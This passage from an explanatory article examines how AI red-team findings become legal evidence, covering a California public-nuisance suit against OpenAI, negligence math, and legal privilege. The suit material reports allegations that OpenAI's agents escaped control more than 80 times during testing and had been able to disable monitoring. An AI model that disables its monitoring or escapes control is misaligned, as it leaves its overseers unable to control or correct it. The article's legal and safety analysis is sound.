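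The suit relies on two bodies of law that legislators did not write for AI. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

Much of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) concerns the difference between what OpenAI promised and what it did. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but that it broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. A prosecutor can compare an organization's logs with the policies it writes under the framework's Govern function.

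Bonta also uses OpenAI's disclosure to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI could give this number only because it had kept count. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are incidents the company reported itself, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that its agents had been able to disable monitoring, and a research report the company published a month later on the difficulty of supervising more capable models.

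Bonta also accuses OpenAI of revealing too little, so this is a weaker reason for other companies to keep quiet than it looks. He says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Such a limited response looks worse because, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, the company had promised in September to err on the side of transparency about such incidents even when their significance was uncertain.

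OpenAI also relies on its testing record. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

The direct penalties could be small or very large. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted once against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But a court might count each misleading statement, or each person who received one. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, partly under the same law, based on a count of its deceptive marketing communications for pelvic mesh. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He is seeking a court order changing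 how OpenAI tests its models too, which could matter more to the company than the fines.

The deception claim may lead lawyers to prefer vague policies, because a promise of "constant oversight" is easier to prove false than a promise to "take safety seriously." The retailer had to rewrite that kind of vague policy before anyone could test it. Vague wording helps a company much less against the nuisance claim, which depends on the danger to the public.

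Other plaintiffs are using similar material. Earlier in November, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups drew up a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws on press accounts of incidents, including reports that the companies themselves were investigating thousands of them. In a separate case about harm to ChatGPT's users, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. If a company doesn't fix a problem found by a red team, the finding is a dated record of that kind of warning.

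### How an open finding becomes evidence

Many American courts have used a test for negligence that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is negligent if it failed to take a precaution whose cost, B, was less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

The retailer's testers found that the agent revealed a fictional customer's address in 1 of 500 hostile conversations. If attackers hold 2,000 such conversations a month, the retailer should expect about four leaks. If each leak does the customer $1,000 of harm, the expected loss is $4,000 a month. Suppose a one-time repair costs $3,000. A customer who sued would normally have to pay an expert to estimate the probability of a leak, but here the retailer has already measured and recorded it.

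A signed acceptance of the risk would make this worse. An executive who accepts losses from improper refunds is mostly risking the retailer's money, but accepting that the agent will disclose four addresses a month means accepting harm to other people, and a jury is likely to see it that way.

The statutory defenses wouldn't help much in such a case. Colorado's 2024 defense applied only to actions by the attorney general, and the Texas defense applies only to actions under that state's AI act. A customer could sue under other laws and ask the court to order the retailer to hand over its red-team reports.

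Managers who conclude that it is safer not to test would usually be mistaken, because a court can also consider what a reasonable company would have found out. NIST and OWASP have published lists of known attacks on AI, so a company that gives an agent access to money or customer records will have trouble arguing that nobody could have expected prompt injection. Without tests, the company would also have no evidence that it had taken care, and a thief could still find the weakness.

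The greater danger is testing without the money or staff to make repairs. Most of the serious AI flaws in Cobalt's figures had not been fixed, so many companies probably hold documents that could hurt them before a jury. The retailer should set aside a repair budget before it hires testers. If it can't repair a serious flaw quickly, it can withdraw the affected tool until it is fixed and record when it did so.

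Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff generally can't prove a company's negligence by pointing to a repair it made after the harm, which removes one reason to delay repairs. The rule doesn't protect a test report the company already had when the harm occurred.

### Hiding results behind legal privilege

Companies can try to keep test results confidential by having a law firm hire the testers. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared because of expected litigation. If the testers report to a lawyer who is advising the company on its legal risks, the company may be able to withhold their report from someone who sues it.

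This protection can fail. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its 2019 data breach, even though the bank had the consultant work under its outside lawyers. The bank already had a contract with the same consultant, and the court concluded that it would have obtained a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. By that reasoning, regular red teaming of the kind NIST suggests is unlikely to qualify for work-product protection, because a careful company would do it anyway.

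Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* in 1981. The retailer might withhold its testers' letter to a lawyer, but a plaintiff could still ask an engineer under oath whether the agent had ever revealed an address.

Keeping test results secret also conflicts with using them as a legal defense. To use the Texas defense, a company has to produce evidence that it discovered the violation by testing. Courts generally don't let a party rely on the favorable part of a privileged report while withholding the rest. The retailer would therefore have to choose between keeping its red-team report secret and using it as a defense, possibly before it knows which it will need.

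Privilege can also slow the repairs. Lawyers protect a report partly by limiting who reads it, and the engineer who has to fix the order database may not be allowed to see it. A sensible compromise is to keep the technical findings in ordinary records, stated factually (for example, "a second refund in 6 of 50 repetitions"), and to ask for legal advice in a separate document. The lawyers can then discuss the retailer's liability in confidence while the engineers work on the repair.
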